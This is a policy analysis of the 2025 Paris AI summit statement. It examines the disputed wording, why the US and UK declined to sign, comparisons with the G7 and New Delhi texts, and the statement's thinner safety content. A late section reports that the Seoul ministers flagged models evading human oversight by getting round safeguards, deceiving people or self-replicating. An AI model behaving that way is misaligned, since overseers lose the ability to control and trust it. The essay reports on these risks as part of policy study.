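The words "open", "safe" and "trustworthy" in the Paris statement caused less argument than "inclusive" and "sustainable", perhaps because hardly anyone opposes AI with those qualities. But some of them already had a history in American policy. The Trump administration also had strong views on the subjects of two less conspicuous phrases, information integrity and market concentration.

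### What "open" means

The copy of the statement from the Prime Minister of Canada contains "open" three times and "openness" once. The meaning varies, and the Élysée's French translation helps distinguish the senses.

| Place | English | French | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | "open AI models" | *modèles d'IA ouverts* | Models that anyone can download and adapt |
| Paragraph 2 | "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" | *approche inclusive ouverte et multipartite* | A process that outsiders can join |
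| Paragraph 3, second priority | "open, inclusive, transparent" | *ouverte à tous* | AI that everyone can use |
| Paragraph 3, on the Public Interest AI Platform | "openness and transparency" | *de l'ouverture et de la transparence* | Probably the sharing of models, data and code |

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone run and change the model. "Open-source" usually implies publishing more, such as the code. The signatories do not specify how much a developer has to publish for a model to count as open. They also limit their support for open models to those that comply with each country's own rules, so a government could sign and still restrict the release of models it considers dangerous.

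Making AI open to everyone is a different aim from releasing a model's weights. A company can offer a chatbot worldwide while keeping the weights secret, and a downloadable model is of little use to people who cannot afford the computers to run it.

### Why France favoured openness

More than six months before the summit, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) described openness as France's answer to the American and British focus on dangerous frontier models. Its main evidence was a report by the French government's AI commission, whose leader was also organising the summit. The commission largely dismissed those dangers as hype and suspected that they served to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of already dominant, mostly American companies.

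The commission was referring to a rule proposed in President Biden's October 2023 AI order that would require American providers of computing power to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. It called the rule an attempt to slow AI development abroad, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination.

France also had an industrial interest in openness. Its best-known AI company, Mistral, had built its strategy around open models and was worth about 2 billion dollars at the time. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and more broadly wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. Pouget warned that France would have to convince other countries that it was not just protecting its own companies.

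French openness was therefore partly directed against the Biden administration's policy. Trump had revoked the order that the commission complained about by the time of the summit. In Paris, Vance made a version of the French argument, saying that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

### American policy on open models

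Trump's AI order of 23 January 2025 does not mention open models. Vance offered other countries a "spirit of openness and collaboration", by which he meant partnerships, and praised America's "open regulatory environment", by which he meant light regulation.

The administration set out its position in July 2025, in an AI Action Plan that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policies, reproduces. One section is headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The White House gives three practical reasons for doing so:

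- Start-ups can use open models without depending on the provider of a closed one.
- Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company.
- Academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models. The government's role is to create a "supportive environment", for example by making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power. The plan also puts the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in charge of promoting open models among smaller businesses. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that the same agency ran a public consultation on open weights under Biden.

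Few people could have expected this change of emphasis in February. Semafor called the support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, described it as one of the most striking departures from Biden's policy.

The July plan and the Paris statement both support open models, but France and the United States wanted them for nearly opposite reasons. France hoped they would make other countries less dependent on American companies. The White House wrote that open models could become global standards and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets this as an attempt to win back users from Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which appeal to countries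 worried about their sovereignty.

American companies have since adopted some of the French reasoning. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), they argue that open weights create competition and keep customers from being locked in to a single provider, which they say benefits "American sovereignty".

The American policy on open models, published after the February summit, did not conflict with the summit statement. Britain's stated objections did not concern openness in any sense.

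The French wording, *ouverte à tous* ("open to all"), is harder to reconcile with American policy. In its Action Plan, the White House wants to deny "foreign adversaries" access to advanced computing power, and offers to export American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". But the English text has only "open", and Biden had also restricted chip exports while supporting wider access to AI in general terms. American officials could have done the same in Paris.

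### The history of "safe, secure and trustworthy"

The signatories use the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" twice, each time at the end of a longer list of adjectives. Biden had used the same words in the title of his executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order's first principle was that developers and agencies should test AI systems for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology before putting them to use. The title stood for much more than technical safety, since the order also set out principles on workers' rights, privacy, and equity and civil rights.

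Five months later, the United States took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to the UN when it proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an article in an international law journal, traces the resolution's use of the phrase to Biden's order. Britain was one of the more than 120 co-sponsors that Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2024), counted in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*.

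The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the United States proposed less than a year before the Paris statement, defines such systems as non-military ones that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and "sustainable development oriented", among other things. The definition therefore includes both adjectives in the Paris statement's title, "inclusive" and "sustainable".

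Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Three days later, he issued a second order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed. The second order's text in the Federal Register (2025) gives the full title of Biden's order, which includes the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy". When the Paris statement came out, the second order had been in force for less than three weeks.

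One can reasonably infer that the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" had become associated with a discarded policy, but no American official has said so, and no press account of the talks lists the phrase among the American objections. DW (2025) quoted the whole priority, from "open" to "trustworthy", in its report on the refusal. The Times stopped its quotation after "ethical" in its passage about the language that Washington wanted removed. It may have done so only for length, but the shortened quotation does not support the idea that "safe, secure and trustworthy" was a problem.

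The words were also used outside Biden's order. The G20 adopted principles on "trustworthy AI" in 2019, during Trump's first term. Trump's Action Plan still has government experts evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. American officials do sometimes use other adjectives now. The US government's *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls for "secure, robust, and resilient" AI, but it is about military uses, where nobody would expect the vocabulary of a civilian order.

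### Information integrity

In the statement's fifth paragraph, the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk it names. To a European official this probably meant deepfakes, foreign propaganda and false stories that AI makes easy to produce. Trump's officials had reason to read it differently. On his first day in office the president had signed an order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", which Tasioulas and colleagues connect with Vance's remarks in Paris on ideological bias. Vance also attacked rules on misinformation in the same speech.

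In the Action Plan, issued five months after the summit, the White House told NIST, the government's standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction is consistent with the January order and Vance's speech, so it probably reflects a view that the administration already held in February. An administration with that view is unlikely to have wanted to promise more work on misinformation in an international statement.

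Some American campaigners object to the term "information integrity". In *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship*, C-Fam, a conservative group that follows the UN, calls the Secretary-General's principles for information integrity a blueprint for censorship. C-Fam does not speak for the US government, but its complaint shows how people who share Vance's concerns can associate a technical-sounding phrase with censorship.

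The promise is vague enough to allow several policies. A government could address risks to information integrity by removing posts, which Vance opposed, or by labelling AI-generated images so that viewers know where they come from. The Action Plan also contains policies that would fit. The White House wants courts to be able to detect fake evidence, and it asks government experts to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration was evidently worried about some kinds of AI-generated falsehood, but it objected to governments deciding which opinions count as false.

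The United States had also accepted the term before, when it and its co-sponsors warned in the UN resolution of March 2024 that badly designed AI could "undermine information integrity". The Biden administration was in office then, so this is weak evidence of the Trump administration's view.

The UK government's *The UK is committed to doing all we can* uses "information integrity" to describe one of Britain's own aims at the UN, and its *The UK is deeply concerned by the growing threats to information integrity* cites sanctions on a Russian firm that spreads false content on social media. Britain is therefore unlikely to have shared any American objection to the phrase.

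### Market concentration

The third priority is to promote AI innovation by creating favourable conditions and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". The missing comma after "concentration" makes it sound as if market concentration drives the recovery. The French translation has *soutenant ainsi* ("thereby supporting"), which shows that the drafters expected industry to benefit from more competition.

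The statement did not name any companies, but the dominant ones were mostly American, and the French commission had already commented on their position. A foreign government that acted on the statement's priority of avoiding market concentration, by bringing a competition case for instance, would probably have acted against an American firm. Vance told the summit that the administration was troubled by reports of governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies" and that America "cannot and will not accept that". Tasioulas and colleagues think he meant the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which deal with online content, not competition, but his warning was broad enough to cover competition cases too.

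Worldcrunch cites Trump's closeness to the heads of the large American companies as a reason for the dispute over regulation. On that view, the phrase "avoiding market concentration" could have looked like an invitation to target those companies.

Vance, however, had once called for breaking up Google and had praised Lina Khan, who pursued large technology companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces American competition and consumer law. In Paris he promised to keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field. Tasioulas and colleagues doubt the administration's commitment to this, since Khan's successor had signalled a retreat from her policies. The Action Plan gives some support to their doubt, because in it the White House orders a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden so that they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".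 The White House does not specify whether it means competition cases.

Biden was much closer to the Paris wording. In his 2023 order, he wanted the government to deal with dominant firms that use their chips, computing power, cloud storage or data to disadvantage competitors. Under Trump, the United States still wanted more competition in AI, and the Action Plan's passage on open models is largely about helping small firms. But it was much less willing to let other governments decide when an American company had become too big. The Paris statement does not give them that power, so the conflict depends on what a signatory might later use the statement to justify.

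### Why neither phrase appears in the press reports

None of the press accounts of the American objections mentions information integrity or market concentration. Tasioulas and colleagues come closest when they compare Vance's speech with the statement's priority on market concentration to question his sincerity about competition. They do not claim that this wording kept the United States from signing.

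The lack of reported American objections to either phrase is weak evidence that the Americans did not mind them, since the reports rest on very few sources. An official who tells a reporter that multilateral language was the problem may not list every other complaint, and reporters prefer to quote words from the title rather than a clause in the fifth paragraph. Both phrases were already in the leaked January draft, so the Americans had time to notice them.

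On information integrity, Vance's speech is the stronger reason for doubt. He complained about misinformation rules to leaders who were about to endorse a promise on that subject, yet he does not mention the promise in any account of the speech. He may have wanted to avoid embarrassing his hosts, though the rest of the speech does not suggest it.

Of the two phrases, "information integrity" remains more likely to have bothered the US administration, which acted against misinformation policy both before and after the summit. This argument rests entirely on the phrase's conflict with American policy. Commentators made the same kind of argument about "inclusive", which conflicted less with that policy but received much more press coverage.

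## The disputed wording in texts the two governments did sign

Most of the evidence about which phrases kept the United States and Britain from signing in Paris is second-hand, but it can be checked against other AI texts that both governments accepted. Both signed the main texts at Bletchley and Seoul, and after Paris both joined a G7 statement on AI in June 2025 and the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026. If a government signed a text containing a certain word, that word alone cannot have been an absolute obstacle for it at that time.

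However, governments accept or reject a text as a whole and often put up with phrases they dislike to get something else. A signature therefore shows only that a government could tolerate a phrase.

### Counting the words

The table compares four texts with two later ones. The first four are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the two Seoul texts in the Australian Government copy, and the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The later two are the G7's *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025) and the New Delhi declaration as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

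The counts cover only the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, footnotes, annexes and lists of signatories. "Inclusive" also covers "inclusivity", and "sustainable" covers "sustainability". "Environment" covers related words such as "environmental", but only where they refer to nature rather than, for example, conditions for business. The UN row excludes UNESCO. A phrase can count in more than one row, as "United Nations Sustainable Development Goals" does.

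| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | G7, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Environment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sustainable | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sustainable Development Goals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
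| UN | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| US and UK signed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

"Sustainable" is the only word in the table that appears more often in the Paris statement than in each of the three earlier texts. "Inclusive" appears less often in the Paris statement than in any of them, but the statement is about a third shorter than the Bletchley Declaration, so the two use the word at almost the same rate. The Bletchley Declaration also notes the importance of "inclusive AI", in the same clause that mentions the digital divide.

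Some of the earlier wording was also stronger. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders called for policy frameworks that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable AI. The Paris signatories listed gender equality only as a topic for a global reflection. The ministers in Seoul also encouraged companies to use low-power chips and run environmentally friendly data centres. The Paris statement contains no request to companies as specific as these.

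The word "multilateral", which the Financial Times's source seemed to blame, had also been used before. It appears once each in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Paris statement. The ministers in Seoul stressed "the importance of multilateral discussion to promote AI safety and security", which is more favourable than the Paris statement, which only mentions "multilateral initiatives".

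The Paris statement went further on the UN, though. The Seoul leaders wanted to cooperate through the UN and other organisations, and they welcomed the talks on the Global Digital Compact, which governments had not yet agreed. The Paris statement contains a commitment to create the panel and the dialogue as UN bodies. None of the three earlier texts contains a commitment to create a UN body, so a government could have signed all three and still objected in Paris.

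### A new administration

The simplest explanation for the American refusal is the change of administration. Biden's officials had agreed to the same vocabulary in the three earlier texts, and Trump had been president for only three weeks when the Paris statement came out. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists Bletchley among the steps by which Biden's diplomats embraced a role for international institutions in governing AI, and says the second Trump administration seems to have departed from this approach.

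The United States signed the earlier texts under a previous administration, so its signatures do not show that Trump's officials found the vocabulary acceptable. But the French drafters mostly reused words that the United States had accepted nine months earlier, which makes it harder to blame the refusal on unusual drafting.

But the explanation does not show which words were the problem. Trump's officials might also have refused the Bletchley Declaration if asked to sign it in February 2025, since it mentions climate, the UN goals and inclusive AI. The texts they signed later are better evidence of their preferences.

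### How prominent the words were

The Paris statement may also have made familiar words harder to ignore by putting them in its title and list of priorities. In the Bletchley declaration, "inclusive" mostly describes things other than AI, such as economic growth, a research network and a dialogue, and the development goals come at the end of a long sentence about public services. A sceptical official could have passed over both as diplomatic padding.

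This explanation works better for "sustainable" than for "inclusive". Inclusivity was already prominent in Seoul, where leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and ministers devoted one of the three thematic sections of their text to inclusivity. The British government published the leaders' text, which both it and the United States signed, under the full title "Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

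The Paris title put "inclusive" first, added "sustainable", and dropped "safe" and "innovative". Someone who had accepted "inclusive" as the last of three adjectives might have objected when the other two were dropped. Sustainability gained more prominence than inclusion did, because the Seoul leaders had mentioned sustainability only in passing and the ministers had put it in a paragraph on innovation.

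The two later texts have titles that the US government would not object to. They also omit most of the disputed words from the body, so the American signatures do not show whether the United States would have signed the Paris statement if only its title had been different.

### The G7 statement of June 2025

The G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, four months after the Paris summit. Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025) reports that the member countries agreed on six joint statements, including one on AI. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, and France, which hosted that summit, are all G7 members, so all three agreed to the AI statement.

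The leaders avoided "inclusive", "gender", "diversity" and "climate" but kept several of the aims behind those words. They promised to work with developing countries to increase "access to AI for everyone", which is close to what "inclusive" mostly meant in Paris. They wanted to make AI more energy efficient and preserve natural resources. They also mentioned "negative externalities" three times. Economists use this term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as pollution.

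The passage on women is more surprising, because raising the share of women in a workforce is much closer to what the administration called DEI than anything in the Paris statement is. The leaders committed to "increasing women's representation in the AI talent pool at all levels" and to encouraging girls to study science and technology. In the same sentence, they promised to encourage "members of communities left behind by globalization", a group that Trump often speaks for.

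The administration would have struggled to accept this commitment if it had applied its opposition to DEI strictly to the content of international texts. Its signature suggests that it objected to the vocabulary more than the aims, or that American negotiators were less strict than the January orders implied. The negotiators may also have accepted this passage because they wanted the rest of the text.

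The G7 leaders also mentioned the UN, promising to close digital divides "in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact". The Trump administration was therefore willing to accept a text that cited both the UN and the compact, the agreement behind the AI panel and the dialogue. But the G7 leaders cited the compact only on digital divides and did not mention the two bodies, so the Paris commitment to start them is more likely to have been a problem than the word "UN".

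The text also names Current AI, a public interest AI organisation that came out of the Paris summit, among the initiatives through which the G7 would work with developing countries. The United States was evidently willing to accept a brief reference to one of France's projects.

The US had more influence over this text than over the Paris statement, because the G7 is a small group that works by consensus. The other six members may therefore have given up the missing words to get an American signature, but no published draft confirms this.

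A G7 host can also publish some texts in its own name. Reuters reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, planned a separate chair's statement. The prime minister's account of the summit's results credits the G7 Gender Equality Advisory Council with informing the discussions. The phrase "gender equality" therefore appears on the host's website, in a text that American officials did not have to approve.

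### The New Delhi declaration

The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs lists Britain 88th and the United States 89th. It contains 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. An earlier list, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), also includes both governments but not Colombia, Costa Rica or Guatemala. Early reports probably gave lower totals because of late additions, as in Paris.

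The declaration is about as long as the Paris statement, but it contains none of the words in the table. The participants still shared many of the Paris signatories' aims for inclusive and sustainable AI. They supported affordable access to AI for all countries and thought it could "uplift all sections of society". They also stressed energy-efficient AI because of AI's demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as "inclusive" and "human-centric", although the declaration uses neither word.

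The larger differences are on governance. The New Delhi declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives", whereas the Paris statement named organisations and promised UN bodies. The declaration also includes a promise to build shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". It takes note of several new platforms and sets of principles but does not ask any organisation to coordinate policy.

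They also contain repeated assurances that nobody had to do anything, with "voluntary" appearing ten times and "non-binding" three times. The Paris statement was equally non-binding but does not contain that word, and it uses "voluntary" only for commitments from the earlier summits. These assurances might have mattered to an official who feared soft global governance, as Heartney did at the UN.

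The disputed words were gone before the New Delhi summit began, so American officials did not get them removed there at the last minute. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which went to member states on 10 February 2026, contains a revised draft that matches the final text apart from small corrections. American officials may have asked for the change earlier, or the Indian hosts may have avoided the words on their own initiative after seeing what happened in Paris.

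### How American officials explained it

No American official seems to have said publicly why the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, spoke on 20 February, the day before the declaration came out. He did not mention it or the US refusal to sign in Paris (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

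Kratsios described "climate or equity" as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation. This is the clearest American complaint about such language at any of the summits, but neither word is in the Paris statement. He may have meant broader ideas, including inclusion and sustainability, but he did not say so.

Kratsios also linked these themes to control by international bodies. If other officials thought the same way in 2025, the objections to "sustainable" and to global governance were partly the same, and counting words cannot separate them.

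His other remarks fit the endorsement less well. He accused the UN's AI dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and told governments that they did not need to join "purely symbolic" efforts. A day later, his government endorsed a declaration that is largely symbolic. A dislike of symbolism is therefore a weak explanation for the refusal in Paris.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US endorsement of the New Delhi text might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even while Washington rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That reading fits the New Delhi text well. But the Paris statement was not binding either, so the reading explains the US refusal to sign it only if the Americans objected to the UN bodies or doubted that the commitments would remain voluntary.

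Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, told Dawn that the American endorsement showed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved". The New Delhi text does leave out the Paris language on market concentration. But the Paris text placed no duties on AI companies, so their interests alone do not explain why the United States refused it.

The New Delhi declaration drops the vocabulary of inclusion, sustainability, the UN and governance all at once, so the American endorsement does not show which omission mattered. Determining that would require a text that kept "inclusive" but dropped the UN bodies, or the reverse. The G7 statement is a little more informative because it keeps a reference to the UN and a commitment on women, but it also omits the word "governance".

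### The host's agenda

The United States may have objected more to France's plans for the summit than to the statement's wording. Signing might have looked like support for French policy on open AI, or even for the EU laws that Vance had attacked.

On the day Kratsios spoke, the United States and India also signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as quoted by Dawn. According to NDTV's *India, US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order*, they also pledged to move "beyond the paralysis of fear". Kratsios used the summit to offer American AI systems to partner countries, with finance for those that could not easily afford them. Endorsing the host's declaration was an easy way to help this effort.

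Some of India's aims also suited the American effort to sell AI abroad. The participants wanted developing countries to get affordable access to AI, and Kratsios wanted those countries to buy it from American companies. The United States could have presented wider access as an export market in Paris too, but the Paris statement combined that aim with a French-backed public interest platform and a priority to avoid market concentration.

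The Trump administration has used similar language elsewhere. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* promotes entrepreneurship, trusted partnership and economic security. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him saying that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. American officials prefer this language, as these texts show, but they did not insist on it in the New Delhi declaration, which they also endorsed.

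The comparison between France and India is also imperfect. India had co-chaired the Paris summit and signed its statement, and its own summit a year later produced a different text, so the United States may have endorsed that text because of the host, the wording or the passage of time. A proper test of the host's importance would require two hosts to offer the United States the same text.

The United States joined the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, although China, Russia, Iran and Cuba also endorsed it. This weakens another explanation, that American officials refused to sign in Paris because they did not want to appear beside China, unless they had dropped that objection by then.

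### Britain's signatures

Britain's Conservative government agreed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts before Labour came to power in July 2024, so those signatures are not direct evidence of what Labour ministers thought of "inclusive" or "sustainable".

Labour's own publicity is better evidence that it had not renounced the language of inclusion and sustainability. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), published three days before the New Delhi summit opened to leaders, announced support for AI in 40 African languages to make the technology "more inclusive and accessible for millions". The government also listed sustainability among the summit's themes and said that David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, would discuss how AI could drive "inclusive social empowerment" and tackle inequality.

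So the disputed wording probably wasn't why Britain refused to sign in Paris. But the New Delhi declaration, which Britain signed, also casts doubt on the government's official reasons. It does not mention global governance or national security and has only a short passage on secure AI, so by the standards Britain applied in Paris, it should have refused to sign this one too.

The complaint about governance is easier to reconcile with the later signature. The New Delhi participants made no promises about coordination or UN bodies, so a government that had objected to a vague commitment on governance could reasonably sign the text.

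This does not work for national security, because Britain endorsed a second text that also lacked material on it. Perhaps British officials expected more in Paris and had lowered their expectations a year later. The G7 statement fits the complaint better, because in it the G7 leaders wanted AI that "promotes our national security". But the British government has not publicly compared the three texts.

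The signatures are also consistent with the suspicion that Britain followed the United States, since the two governments made the same choice on all six texts in the table. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost every government involved accepted the five texts other than the Paris statement, which was the only one that a sizeable group of earlier participants did not sign.

Britain differed from Washington over the Coalition for Sustainable AI and the members of the UN's AI panel, so it probably did not have a general policy of copying American positions. It could still have wanted to avoid a public split over a summit statement in the first weeks of a new US administration. Both governments signed all six texts, so the texts cannot show whether Britain would have signed in Paris if the United States had.

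## Safety content compared with the Bletchley and Seoul texts

The Paris statement keeps much of the earlier summits' vocabulary but drops most of what they agreed about dangerous AI. The word "risk", counting the plural and compounds such as "risk-based", appears 18 times in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 22 times in the Seoul Ministerial Statement (Australian Government copy) and once in the Paris statement.

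This could help explain the refusals, since Britain complained that the statement neglected national security. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the text's broader lack of substance, saying that "this weakness led countries not to sign" (quoted in Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*).

### Dangers and duties in the earlier texts

The Bletchley Declaration says the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because someone deliberately misuses a model or because a model does not do what humans intended, which it calls "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says frontier models could also make disinformation worse.

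The Bletchley Declaration gave developers of frontier AI models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The participating countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies to match, and improve tools for safety testing. They also agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. Most of these commitments were loose, and each country could adapt its policies to its "national circumstances".

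Six months later, the ministers in Seoul were more specific about what a dangerous model might be able to do. They picked out two capabilities that could pose severe risks:

- giving meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that want to make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission

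The ministers also recognised that governments have a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes. In the Statement of Intent, the smaller group of leaders listed further steps they might take, such as exchanging information about models' capabilities and monitoring safety incidents.

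The Seoul texts were no more binding than the Paris statement, and in them ministers mostly "recognize", "acknowledge" and "plan". But unlike the Paris statement, they described what to test a model for.

### The Paris paragraph

In the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement, the paragraph on safety has only 69 words. Almost half are about the earlier summits, and only the last 18 are about future work.

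| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul texts | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Misuse and control problems, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Risks to information integrity |
| Frontier AI | Main concern | Main concern of the safety section | Nothing |
| Loss of human control | "Issues of control" | Deception, getting round safeguards, self-replication | Nothing |
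| Testing and evaluation | Tools and metrics for safety testing | Outside evaluations, shared datasets and guidelines | "Audit", as one field of work for the Public Interest AI Platform |
| Safety institutes | Nothing by name | Cooperation and an international network | Nothing |
| Developers' responsibilities | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | The same, plus voluntary commitments by companies | Nothing beyond noting voluntary commitments |
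| Scientific assessment | A research network | The International AI Safety Report | A UN scientific panel |
| Next steps | Another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Four later meetings, with no particular task on safety |

Elsewhere in the statement, the signatories call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and include safety among the topics for a global reflection. But neither passage identifies a danger that governments should prevent.

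The Paris text adds to the earlier texts on two subjects. The first is a UN panel on AI, which can assess risks on behalf of many more countries than took part in the earlier summits. The second is a promise on information integrity, which is new compared with the Seoul Declaration. Reporters Without Borders noted this addition with approval but found no practical steps to go with it. The governments at Bletchley had already written about disinformation and deceptive content.

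The number of countries may partly explain why the text is thin. CSIS thought having more than 100 countries at the summit made consensus much harder. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, made a similar point to Davies, saying large groups of countries often settle for the "smallest common denominator". Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 13 had not joined any earlier text, either directly or through the EU.

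But the size of the group cannot be the whole explanation. China had accepted the words about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so the drafters did not have to remove them to bring China back into the group. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had both signed the Seoul ministers' statement, including its passages on weapons and human oversight. The early Paris draft that Hersey described also included monitoring of the voluntary commitments, but the drafters later removed that monitoring.

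### The promise on severe-risk thresholds

The Seoul ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

A threshold is a level fixed in advance, above which a developer has to take extra precautions. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define four main kinds:

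- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
- A capability threshold combines what a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate.
- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model.

The US aviation regulator wants the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

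Some AI rules already had training compute thresholds when the ministers met. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* cites 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's AI order, above which models face reporting or oversight requirements. Compute is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and the ministers wanted to consider capabilities and safeguards too.

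Officials made the Seoul promise sound firmer than it was. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The OECD wrote that 27 countries and 16 companies had committed to setting such thresholds. The ministers had only planned to identify thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready. This makes it more striking that the Paris signatories did not mention thresholds. They also did not set a new timetable, as Transformer pointed out when it published the leaked draft.

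The OECD ran a public consultation and an expert survey between August and October 2024, and researchers presented preliminary results to one of its expert groups in November, according to OECD (2025). The Paris drafters could therefore have welcomed this work or asked for its completion.

At the summit, the UK's AI institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds with people from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries. The participants saw two main obstacles to copying aviation's approach. Frontier AI is new and keeps changing, so there is little data on past accidents, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in many different ways. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. Afterward, the OECD still had open questions about how to measure risks and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

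The full survey results came out in August 2025, six months after the summit. Of the 379 experts whom Schuett and colleagues had invited, 166 took part, and they responded to 98 statements. They generally agreed that:

- neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone
- outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed one
- companies should disclose when this happens

They disagreed about the role of training compute and how to justify a particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues concluded that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". They also warned that the survey might have made thresholds look desirable because it did not directly ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

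The companies did more to carry out their part of the Seoul agreements. Sixteen had agreed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and CSIS reports that many did. According to the OECD, these frameworks often contain capability thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The Paris signatories indirectly acknowledge these thresholds when they "note" voluntary commitments. But each company sets its own thresholds, whereas the ministers intended them to be shared.

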